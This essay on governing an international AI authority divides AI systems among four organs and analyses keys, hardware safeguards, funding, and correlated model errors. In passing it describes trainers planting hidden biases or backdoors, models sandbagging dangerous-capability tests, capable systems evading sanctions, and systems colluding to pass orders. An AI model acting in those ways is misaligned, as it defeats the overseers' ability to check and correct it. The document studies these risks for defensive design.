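- *Software executes.* Agents bid for the tasks, and the work then runs through programs that stay within the contract's terms. The agent doing the work has to lodge a tamper-evident record of it before anybody evaluates the result.
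- *Humans adjudicate.* A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, punish their owners and change the basic rules.

Ruan and Zhang limit the information available to each branch. The legislating agents have access to how well past work went but not to the software's internal state. The executing software has access to the contract but not to the debate that led to it. The human judges can see the audit trail and the votes, but they can't give orders to the other two branches. The agents can't change the rules that determine their own scores.

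Nobody yet knows whether the design works. The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four sets of rules, ranging from none to the full design, with ten runs of each. From the start, 15% of the agents would be hostile. Halfway through, the experimenters would add 15 more, including a bloc of five that vote identically, and remove the 20 agents with the best reputations. A second experiment would vary the number of agents from 50 to 1,000. So far, Ruan and Zhang report only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts, which they take as evidence that the experiment is feasible. Their comparison with earlier systems nonetheless lists AgentCity's scale as 1,000 agents, although that scale is only planned.

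The design explicitly assumes that at least one branch is honest. It also assumes that four "clerk" agents are trustworthy. These agents register members, run the debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into contracts, which are roughly the jobs of a secretariat. The design therefore doesn't address the problem an international authority would worry about most, which is whether its secretariat can be trusted.

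An earlier working paper by the first author, Ruan (2026), *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, has the same three branches, but its adjudication stage requires independent checks to approve a result before anybody can release it. Its example is an imagined financial settlement across several countries. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes something similar for the computer systems of large companies. One layer of software proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies the authorisation before anything happens. Goujon, who works for IBM, reports no measurements and labels his figures as targets.

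An authority could adopt some of this by requiring each system to lodge a record of its work before anyone judges that work, and requiring a checkpoint to refuse any order that lacks the right organ's authorisation. But AgentCity disciplines an agent by taking money from its owner or giving its work to a competitor, and an authority cannot fine its council or replace its court with a cheaper one. A program can check whether a task stayed within its budget, but deciding whether a state has broken a treaty means judging incomplete and often secret evidence, which the state will dispute.

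AgentCity separates its agents by the kind of work they do, and the same agents that write the contracts also bid for the work. An authority instead needs to separate its systems by whom they obey.

### An undeclared data centre

Suppose that Northland, an invented country, sits on the authority's 15-member council, which needs ten votes to order anything. A warehouse in Northland uses far more electricity than a warehouse should, and about 1,000 AI chips sold to a local distributor have not turned up at any declared site. Northland's government says the building is a cold store. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 chips but are unsure about 1,000, so the services might or might not be able to locate this one.

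The AI system that answers to the assembly drafted the rule requiring such sites to be declared, and the member states adopted it. The courts could strike the rule down if it went beyond the treaty. Sharing the evidence makes no difference at this stage.

How the authority divides the work matters most for detection. If it divides the work by stage, only the secretariat's system looks for undeclared sites, and that system answers to the director-general. If the system links the missing chips to the electricity bill, the director-general asks Northland for an explanation. But if somebody in the director-general's office is friendly to Northland, a single standing order to treat the distributor's records as unreliable could end the case, and no other organ would know to stop it. If the organs share the evidence instead, the systems that answer to the council and the assembly will probably flag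 the site as well, and flags from two of the three systems are enough to open a case.

Sharing creates a different danger here, because Northland is on the council. If its delegates can use the council's system, they may learn about the suspicion on the day it arises, and Northland could quickly move the chips, since 1,000 fit into a few lorries. The draft treaty allows officials to watch a site and search vehicles that leave it, but only once the Council has called an inspection. The treaty that creates the authority would therefore have to deny a suspected state access to the file about it, which only works if someone other than that state controls who can log in to the council's system.

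The council then has to decide whether there has been a breach. Its system, which answers to the council as a whole, prepares an assessment. Under division by stage, that assessment rests on the secretariat's file, and if the council drops the case, the matter probably ends there. Under shared evidence, the assembly has its own assessment. The assembly can't make the finding for the council, but it can make a refusal embarrassing. It would also need the right to meet without the council's permission. The Statute of the IAEA gives members this right by letting a majority of them have a special session called.

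The council decides by vote whether to authorise a response. Its system can draft the inspection order, but Northland needs only five friends on the council to block it, however many systems produce the same finding about the warehouse. Barring suspects from voting would remove Northland's vote but not its friends' votes. Sharing the evidence does little more than make it harder for those friends to claim that they were not convinced. If the council orders the inspection, the courts could suspend the order at Northland's request.

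The secretariat carries out the inspection in both arrangements. Its system, under the director-general, chooses the inspectors, plans the visit and compares the machines they find with the sales records. The council can call off the visit at any point. It helps to have evidence checked twice, but letting each organ's system seal sites on its own would bring back the common-pool problem. Northland can still refuse to let the inspectors in, and no AI system can do much about that from outside unless the chips need a licence signed by several states to keep working.

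Suppose the inspectors get in, find the chips and seal the building, and Northland goes to court. The courts' system, which answers to the judges, helps them compare the order with the treaty, and the judges can have the seals removed. Under division by stage, the judges work from the file the secretariat gives them and would have trouble noticing a missing document. Their system can solve this by comparing the file with their sealed copy of the original evidence.

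The last stage is the audit, which the assembly's system carries out for the member states. Under division by stage, the auditors have only the secretariat's logs, which may show nothing unusual if its system never flagged the warehouse. If the systems share the evidence, the auditors can compare their results. When two other systems flagged the warehouse and the secretariat's did not, the auditors know to check the secretariat's system for the standing order that caused the omission. The assembly can then cut the secretariat's budget until somebody removes the order. But to find the order, the auditors need access to the secretariat's system that the director-general can't limit or switch off.

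## How an organ keeps command of its own AI system

In the Northland example, the auditors needed access to the secretariat's system that the director-general could not limit. But the director-general worries that access wide enough for an audit might also let the auditors control his system. Each organ faces the same risk from the other three, and from the companies and governments that supply its machines. The treaty may assign the courts' system to the judges, but they can still lose control of it through any of the five levers of command, or through the budget that pays for its computers.

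### Instructions

The simplest way to take over an AI system is to give it orders. If the secretariat's engineers wrote the standing orders for the judges' system, they could do a lot of damage by adding one instruction to rely on the secretariat's summaries wherever they conflict with the original documents. The judges would notice only slightly different memos.

International organisations have long had a rule against their human staff taking instructions from outside. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government" or any other outside authority. Member states promise in return not to try to influence them. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961), a lecture Dag Hammarskjöld gave while he was Secretary-General, traces the rule to the League of Nations. The first plan for the League's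 secretariat had nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead built a staff who owed their duties to the League alone.

A ban on outside instructions needs other rules to support it. In 1945 most UN members rejected a proposal that governments should approve the hiring of their own nationals, because approval would have given governments a hold over the staff. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked for the UN. The Secretary-General held that dismissing someone on evidence that a government kept from him would amount to taking instructions from that government. An organ could likewise be asked to act on withheld evidence about its AI. For example, a supplier might tell a court that its system has a dangerous flaw and must go offline, but refuse on security grounds to describe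 the flaw.

Article 100 relies on people who can recognise an improper order and refuse it. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is to accept only instructions that carry its organ's cryptographic signature, a code that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The organ would also keep its own copy of every standing order, on machines that only it runs. These measures would stop the secretariat's engineers from secretly adding instructions, but they would not stop somebody who can change the system's weights or the software that checks the signatures.

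### One trainer and one host

Training a frontier model costs so much that the four organs would probably not each train their own. The authority would more likely use one laboratory, either the secretariat's own or a company's in one member state, to train a single model, make four versions of it and run them all in one data centre. Each organ would formally have its own system, but the secretariat or the company would command all four.

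Before the handover, the trainer could teach the model to treat one state's cases gently, and all four versions would inherit the bias. Afterward, it could send the courts a slightly different update, since every organ installs updates to get security fixes. The host could read the judges' questions to learn which way they were leaning, or slow their system down in the week of a hearing. Its home government might be able to order all of this, or cut off all four organs at once, much as Anthropic's users lost two models in June 2026.

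Testing would catch some of this, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that subtle, deliberately planted flaws are hard to find in a finished design. They mention the long-standing suspicion that the American National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two encryption standards. These flaws are probably even harder to find in a trained model, because no engineer wrote its weights. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice.

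Aarne and Petrie write about security parts for AI chips, but two of their remedies also apply to models. One is joint design. If engineers from states that distrust each other have to justify every choice to one another, a choice that makes sense only as a backdoor will stand out. For a model, this would mean jointly reviewing the training data, the training methods and the instructions that shaped its behaviour.

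The other remedy is to use rival suppliers. All of a device's data would pass through two security processors, one built by each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. Countries outside both blocs could trust it as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from 5% of a chip's price to 10%, which seems affordable. Running two models would double the cost, and even models that no one has tampered with will often word the same answer differently. With models, the method would therefore work only for narrow questions, such as whether a site is above the legal limit on chips.

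In a cheaper version, each bloc builds the protective casing for the other's chips, which gives it a strong reason to make the casing hard to break. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the processor that controls whether a chip may run, because the builder could hide a flaw in it and use it to restrict the other side's chips. By the same reasoning, the council could safely provide the locks on the secretariat's machine room, but not the software that controls whether the secretariat's machines start.

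Better hardware could reduce the host's control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor that handles all data going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, it would wipe its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. Weights would leave the case only in encrypted form, and only chosen devices could decrypt them. The judges could then run their model on their own chips in the secretariat's building. The secretariat would supply the power and the network connection but could not read the judges' questions or copy the weights. It could still cut the power or withhold documents.

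Petrie and colleagues also describe a way for one state to give another lasting, private use of its model without letting the recipient alter the model or remove its safeguards. If an organ accepted these terms, the supplier could no longer cut off its access at will. But the organ could not retrain the model, so any bias from the original training would remain. I would not expect a court to accept these terms from a supplier whose home state often appears before it.

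These were still proposals in 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but expected early ones to compromise on security. Devices could also be compromised during production, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in every thousand very thoroughly. If an attacker slips in 1,000 bad devices, the chance that at least one is tested is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 bad devices, it falls below 10%. Cheating on a large scale would therefore be risky, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device. They also suggest giving each customer a random selection of chips, which would make it harder for an attacker to get a bad one to the court.

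Until such hardware is reliable, an organ needs its own staff present where its system runs. Scher and colleagues take a similar view in their draft treaty, which initially gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If an AI authority enforced such a rule and the secretariat did the monitoring, the secretariat's inspectors would be monitoring the court that reviews their work, so someone else would have to inspect the court's machines.

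An organ with a small staff could never check all of this alone. The UN had a similar problem with recruitment, since it had no investigators of its own and relied on governments for information about candidates. According to Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General accepted the information but always made the decision himself. An organ could likewise take advice about a model from several governments and laboratories, provided that its own staff did the last stage of training, held the keys and could change supplier. Even then, four systems built on one base model might share its errors.

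### Keys that no organ holds alone

No organ should be able to perform the most dangerous acts alone, such as copying the weights out of the building or retraining, even on its own system. One safeguard is secret sharing, a cryptographic method Adi Shamir published in 1979. It divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

Suppose any two of the four organs should be able to unlock a file, and the key is the number 7. The arithmetic uses a clock with eleven hours numbered 0 to 10, so 11 counts as 0, 12 as 1 and so on. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3*x* for each organ, where *x* is 1 for the council, 2 for the assembly, 3 for the courts and 4 for the secretariat. The results are 10, 13, 16 and 19, which on this clock are 10, 2, 5 and 8. Each organ receives its own number.

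The council and the courts can find the key by combining what they know. The council knows that the key plus the random number makes 10, and the courts know that the key plus three times the random number makes 5. Subtracting the council's equation from the courts' leaves twice the random number equal to −5, which is 6 on the 11-hour clock. So the random number is 3 and the key is 7.

The council on its own knows only that the key and the random number add up to 10. The key could be any whole number from 0 to 10, each as likely as before. It takes two points to fix a straight line on a graph. To require three organs, the computer would use a curve that takes three points to fix. Real keys have dozens of digits, so guessing is hopeless.

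Whoever creates the key and hands out the shares can see the whole key, and so can whoever controls the machine that combines them. If the secretariat controls both steps, the other organs' shares give them no protection. Cryptographers have ways to create and use a key without anyone holding all of it. Alternatively, a chip can check several separate signatures, so no key has to be rebuilt. The two 2025 reports take this approach. Aarne and Petrie would have the chips accept new rules only when all the participating states, or a large proportion of them, have signed. Petrie and colleagues add that chips could require several states' approval for a large new training run.

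The choice of *k* also determines who can block an act, because if *k* of *n* signatures are needed, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block it by refusing to sign. If the courts' system could start only with signatures from three of the four organs, the council and the secretariat could together keep it from starting. Requiring a split key for everyday use would therefore put the judges under the command of the other organs, which the division was meant to prevent.

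Aarne and Petrie reverse this for operating licences, the signed, expiring permissions that a chip needs to run. In the version they think is least open to abuse, a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so chips stop only if all of those states refuse. That would suit an organ's daily work. Retraining or copying weights should require more signatures, always including the organ's own, since otherwise the other three organs could retrain the judges' system against the judges' will. How many organs should have to consent to each kind of act is a separate, difficult question.

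Updates need similar care. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every set of rules should expire after perhaps three months, and that a majority could extend the old rules when the states cannot agree on new ones. This stops one state from extracting concessions by threatening to let the rules lapse. But they also describe a state that secretly finds a way around the chips' rules and then refuses to sign the repair, so that it alone can evade them. An organ that had broken into another's system could block a repair in the same way. Letting a majority force repairs through would prevent this, but a hostile majority could then call any change a repair. I don't see a clean way to avoid both problems.

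As a last safeguard on the off switch, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could permanently allow some uses once particular authorities have approved them. This could guarantee the courts a minimum, such as an older, well-tested model that nobody can ever take away.

### What a signature does not settle

A split key limits who may start or change a system, but it has no effect on what the system then decides. If somebody has trained a new version of the council's model to favour one bloc, three organs could all sign it without knowing, because none of them can read the model file.

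Aarne and Petrie find the same limit in rules built into chips. The chip would have to work out from technical information whether a computation is dangerous, but the harm often comes from what somebody does with the result. In their example, a chip can't easily determine that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

Testing before signing would help. Petrie and colleagues think chips could certify a model's score on a given test without revealing the model. However, a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose on tests for dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust against this as a very difficult open problem. Governments may also try to influence the people who sign, as they have always done with the people who run international organisations.

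### Three officials for three blocs

In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, angry at Hammarskjöld's handling of the UN operation in the Congo, proposed to deal with that influence by making it official. On 24 September he told the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the UN needed a three-part leadership, according to the Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960). On 3 October he asked the General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people representing the socialist, Western and neutral states.

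Khrushchev's argument against a single Secretary-General is better than its reputation. The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records him conceding that the West would never trust a Secretary-General from a socialist country, and asking why he should trust theirs. If the world disarmed and the UN had an army, he asked, who would command it? He did not want the fate of millions to depend on one man's conscience. Many governments would have the same objection to one person commanding an authority's AI systems. He had a much weaker reply to the objection that three heads would paralyse the UN, which was that the three would simply have to take wise decisions that respected everybody's interests.

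The veto became explicit in March 1961, in the talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet side had already agreed to a single impartial administrator for the control system, but now wanted a council of three that could do nothing unless all three agreed (U.S. State Department). In *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, the American negotiator, Dean, called the plan "an absolute veto" on the working of the control system. In May a British MP asked whether each of the three would have a veto, and the government said yes, adding that it would not accept a version with majority voting either (UK Parliament, 1961). Few neutral countries supported the idea, according to Time's *The Three Horses*, and the UN kept its single Secretary-General.

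Khrushchev wanted to divide one office among blocs, whereas the four-organ plan divides different functions among organs. Each of his three officials would have answered to a group of governments, which Article 100 forbids. The Soviet Union had co-sponsored that article in 1945. That year's delegates also rejected a milder version, in which the organs that elect the Secretary-General would have elected his deputies too. Opponents thought these deputies would answer to whoever had elected them.

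An AI authority could end up with Khrushchev's arrangement without anybody proposing it. To avoid depending on a single supplier, it might have an American company build the council's system, a Chinese company the assembly's and a European one the courts'. If those companies went on training and hosting the systems after delivery, each organ would in effect have a bloc's official inside it. Using different suppliers protects the organs only if the suppliers give up control of the systems when they hand them over.

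### Money and appointments

An organ can control its system's chips, keys and signatures and still lose the system if another organ replaces its leaders or stops funding it. The clearest warning is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, won a second term by acclamation in May 2000. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign over his management.

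He refused, and in March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. It got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the two thirds of all members it needed. The United States then secured a special session of the Conference, the full membership, which dismissed him on 22 April with immediate effect. The vote was 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states present voted to remove him. He maintained that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed, but the judges did not rule on whether it had.

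Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's reach. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003 and set the dismissal aside. It found the stated reasons extremely vague. It also held that if states could remove the head of an organisation at will, the organisation's officials would be open to pressure. Grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005, plus €50,000 for moral injury.

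*The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* treats the ruling as consolidating the autonomy of international organisations. That seems right as law, but the ruling came almost 15 months after Bustani's removal, too late to protect him in the job. He did not ask for reinstatement, and by his own account the OPCW had found a successor within two months. A court that reviewed the capture of an AI system a year afterwards would be in a worse position, because the new owners could have retrained the system by then.

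The OPCW's members could appoint a Director-General only on the council's recommendation, but Bustani pointed out that the treaty had no provision for dismissing one. The members removed him on their own, just after the council had declined to act. A treaty for an AI authority should therefore require at least as much consent to replace, retrain or disconnect an organ's system as to install it. The hearing should come before any of these changes, and the old system should keep running until the hearing ends.

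Funding needs a similar rule. The assembly has good reasons to control spending, and cutting the secretariat's budget is one of its few effective ways to influence it. But if the assembly can also cut the courts' computing budget, it can limit how much evidence the judges can read. The US Constitution bars Congress from reducing a sitting judge's pay. The equivalent for AI would be a guaranteed minimum of computing for each organ, paid for several years ahead so that a large contributor could not threaten to withhold one year's payment.

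Finally, the appointments of the engineers who hold an organ's keys need protection, although they are the least visible. In 1961 Hammarskjöld warned about officials on loan from their governments for a year or two, who depend on those governments for their future careers. He accepted a reasonable number of them but thought that more than about a third would seriously strain the secretariat's independence. An organ's AI team might have only a dozen people, and the best candidates will usually be on leave from a national agency or one of a few companies. A single engineer on loan with the right to install updates could matter more than any of the judges.

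## Whether separate AI systems judge independently

Even if an organ fully controls its AI system, that system can make the same mistakes as the other organs' systems. For example, the judges' system might wrongly approve an order to seal a data centre because it was trained on much the same text as the council's.

### How shared mistakes change the odds

Suppose, using invented figures, that an order needs approval from all four organs' systems and that each system wrongly approves 20% of unwarranted orders. If the systems make their mistakes independently, all four will approve the same unwarranted order 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of the time, or about once in 600 attempts.

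Now suppose that in a tenth of cases, something the four systems have in common makes them all respond the same way. A bad order gets through 20% of the time in those cases and 0.16% of the time in the others. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.0016 = 2.1%, about 13 times what it would be if the systems always judged independently, even though each system on its own is as reliable as before.

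If each of *n* systems passes a bad order with probability *p*, and they respond identically in a share *s* of cases and independently in the rest, the chance that all of them pass it is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ. The first term does not depend on *n*, so adding systems cannot reduce the risk below *sp*. For example, if *p* is 20%, adding a fifth system to four fully independent ones would cut the risk from 0.16% to 0.03%. If the systems respond identically in a tenth of cases, adding a fifth would cut it only from 2.1% to 2.0%.

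In this model, *s* is also the correlation between any two systems' mistakes. If it is 0, one system is no more or less likely to be wrong when the other is, and if it is 1, they are always wrong together. Researchers have measured this correlation in real language models.

### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

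Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure discounts the agreement any two accurate models would show by chance, and they compared each model only with others of similar ability from different developers.

The models of 2026 fit the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time. But the correlation between their mistakes averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In statistics, *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.4.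 Four organs with systems this similar would be equivalent to about 1.5, and in the invented example above, 11% of bad orders would get past all four.

Unanimity among AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges.

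Two other results come closer to an authority's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, less than the best single model's 91%, although 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 real events, some of them geopolitical, whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. These models are now old, but the studies of newer ones give little reason to expect the problem has gone away.

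Buying from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. On Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, having the same developer raised a pair of models' agreement on wrong answers by only 7 and 2 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models. The evidence is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that interpret images, reports a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, while *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports no clear family effect among 15 small models. In both papers, models from different families still shared many of their errors.

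Four versions of one model would be even less independent. Kim and colleagues found that two models from Meta, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from a separate company, Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, though no connection between them has been publicly stated. An authority that bought from two suppliers could unknowingly get nearly the same system from both.

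Correlations between pairs of systems can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In a second invented case, 2.4% of bad orders fool every system, and each system independently passes 18% of the rest. Each system still passes 20% overall and the correlation between any two is still 0.1, but all four now pass 2.5% of bad orders instead of 2.1%. The difference grows with the size of the group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The estimate from pairwise correlations was a little over 2%.

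Chen's other main result matters more for an authority. He gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. At least one model answered each question correctly when they could choose from a list of answers, but all of them got the same 10 questions wrong when they had to write their own. Most of the other studies use multiple choice, but an organ's system would have to write its own assessment.

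### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests have an answer key, but a council often has to decide questions without one, such as whether a state that answered inspectors late and incompletely has broken the treaty or was only slow. If four systems all call it a breach, there may be no way to tell whether they share an error or are all applying the rule sensibly. Even Kohli's answer key is only the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" could be defensible readings. Spiro's questions come closest to political judgement, but they are about what will happen, and a council must also decide what a state deserves.

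None of these studies tested systems that separate organs had instructed and trained for different jobs. The courts' system, if trained to look for abuses of power, might make quite different mistakes from the council's system. It might also make the same mistakes, because the organs' training would add only a little to what the models had already learned.

The test questions also weren't written to deceive. An official who wants an unwarranted order approved could redraft it until a publicly available model accepts it, and the more alike the models are, the more likely the organs' systems are to accept it too. The measured correlations therefore seem to understate how often the systems would make the same mistake when someone is trying to deceive them, which is the case that matters most.

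Bad answer keys and questions that are hard for every model seem to explain little of the correlations. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among the leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. In the study of small models, removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answers changed the shared error by about a twentieth.

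### When the overseer cannot follow the overseen

Checks can also fail together because the people who use them all lack the same ability. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, starts from a common division of accountability into three parts. Transparency means others can find out what an official did and why. Answerability means the official has to justify those actions to somebody. Sanctions are the consequences for acting badly.

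Human officials face several separate checks, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. Rost gives the example of a central bank that explains its decisions poorly. Legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governor, see whether inflation met the target and appoint someone else next time.

Rost argues that all three checks assume, though nobody has had to spell it out, that overseers can roughly follow the reasoning of those they oversee. If an AI system is far beyond its overseers, all three fail together. The overseers can't interpret its published records or test the explanations it gives at a hearing. Rost thinks sanctions are the easiest of the three to preserve. But even if the overseers can still punish the system, they won't know when to, and a very capable system might find a way around the sanctions.

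The argument is theoretical, and it concerns systems far more capable than any human institution in many fields. Rost doesn't set a sharp threshold, but the problem begins when overseers can no longer evaluate the system for themselves. A judge might reach that point sooner on a narrow technical question, such as whether a training run was dangerous. Rost also considers the objection that a ruler nobody understands was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that central banks and other existing bodies get mixed results under the same standards, so not everything fails them.

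One remedy is to require the council's system to give reasons a judge can follow, which would work if its reasoning were merely hidden. But Rost points out that if the system is useful because it can do things people can't, this requirement gives up some of that advantage.

Rost analyses a single system, but mentions that several systems with different objectives checking each other could change the conclusions. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need something like this, but leaves open whether it would restore oversight. The four-organ plan is one such arrangement. The judges would use their own system to evaluate the council's, so all three checks would depend on whether the judges' system was good enough and whether it made different mistakes from the council's.

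The judges would also have trouble evaluating their own system. But if the two systems disagree, the judges can ask each to show exactly where the other went wrong, and may be able to check a single disputed document even when they can't evaluate the whole analysis. If the systems agree, the judges learn little, because both may have made the same mistake.

### A weaker court and a stronger council

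The courts could easily end up with a weaker system than the council, which deals with emergencies and can argue for the best model on security grounds. A court that hears a few cases a year looks like a place to save money.

Kim and colleagues studied models that mark other models' answers without an answer key. The marking model gave weaker models too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It gave stronger models too little credit, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it got wrong. Goel and colleagues also found that models scored similar models more generously, even after allowing for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a better Llama model 67%.

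A made-up example shows how this would affect a court. Suppose the council's system gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no findings wrong, and the courts' system would get 200 of the same findings wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 10 findings. The courts' system will then flag 40 of the council's errors but also 190 correct findings, so fewer than one in five of its flags will be justified. If it shares all 50 of the council's errors, it will flag none of them and still flag 150 correct findings. In either case, the judges might soon start ignoring its flags.

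The weaker system may still be useful, because checking that a cited document exists and supports the claim usually takes less skill than building the case. If the treaty requires the council's system to cite evidence and a treaty article for every step of a finding, the courts' system can check the steps one by one. It will have more trouble detecting what the council's system left out, so the courts' sealed copy of the evidence matters even more when their system is weaker.

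A weaker model can also correctly answer some questions that a stronger one gets wrong. Goel and colleagues used the answers of small models to train larger ones, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. The larger models improved most where the two had differed most at the start, and they learned to answer some questions correctly that they got wrong when trained on the true answers. Even the larger models were small by current standards, so this only hints at what would happen if a court had last year's model and the council had this year's.

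A weaker system can be more useful as a veto than as a vote. Chen found that when models of unequal quality vote, the weaker ones often outvote the strongest, and the result is worse than using the strongest alone. But if each organ's system can veto an order, adding a weaker one can help. Three systems that each pass 20% of bad orders and always make the same mistakes will together pass 20%, and a fourth copy would not change that. Adding a worse system that passes 35% of bad orders, but makes its mistakes independently, would lower the total to 7%. It would also block more orders that the authority ought to carry out, and how many organs should have to consent to an act depends partly on how many such orders would be lost.

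### Ways to make the systems differ

The natural first step is to choose systems from different developers and countries, trained on different data. Törnberg adds that records of each model's origin would help to identify shared errors. An authority with such records might avoid accidentally buying two closely related models. But Kohli's nine models, which included two Chinese ones and a French one, were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

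Spiro suggests that models are alike because they learn from the same public internet, are trained similarly on human feedback and share a basic design. Nobody has yet shown which of these matters most. Training a model on separate data might make it less like the others, but it would be very expensive. Making a model less similar without making it less capable is an open problem, according to Goel and colleagues.

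The United States and China lead in AI, so a treaty that required four models from four countries for the sake of diversity would probably give at least two organs weaker ones, and the organs would bargain hard over who got them. It might be better to give every organ one of the strongest models and have them all consult a few weaker, different ones as well. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the mistakes of leading models and those of much weaker open ones. Adding five weak models to six leading ones raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The results for accuracy were inconsistent. On one set of questions, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another set, it was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for those three.

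Giving the judges' system as much computing power as the others would let it read the whole file several times, which would remove some mistakes but not those it shares with other systems. In the study of small models, each model's error had a random part, which differed from run to run and so would average out, and a part tied to the question, which other models largely shared. Equal shares would also be wasteful, because the secretariat watches thousands of sites and the courts hear only a few cases. Guaranteeing the courts as much computing *per case* as the council used would use less computing overall and protect them better.

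Human reviewers make more varied mistakes than models do, and on Spiro's questions the combined forecast of a human community was far more accurate than that of any of the three models. But reviewers are slow, and they may absorb the systems' errors by reading their memos. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 forecasts that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared and found no clear sign of it, but the test was too small to rule it out, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. Spiro also found some evidence, from only five categories of question, that the models had picked up biases people already had, which human reviewers would have trouble noticing.

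The authority could limit human review to a random sample of cases and the most serious orders, and have reviewers record their view of the raw evidence before they see any system's answer. Even this would take experts away from inspections, and they may have only hours to review a serious order.

*Planted cases.* Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which systems fail together. An authority could mix invented violations and unwarranted draft orders in with the real ones. This would measure how often all the systems fail at once, which the correlations between pairs can't do. If all four systems pass the same 2% of bad orders, 100 planted orders would miss the problem about 13% of the time, while 300 would almost certainly reveal it. Somebody would have to write hundreds of convincing fakes and keep them secret from the organs and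 their suppliers, since a trainer who had seen them could teach a system to pass. The results would also be weak evidence about systems or officials that had agreed to let each other's orders through, because they could behave perfectly in any test they recognised.

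## Collusion among organs, blocs of states and AI systems

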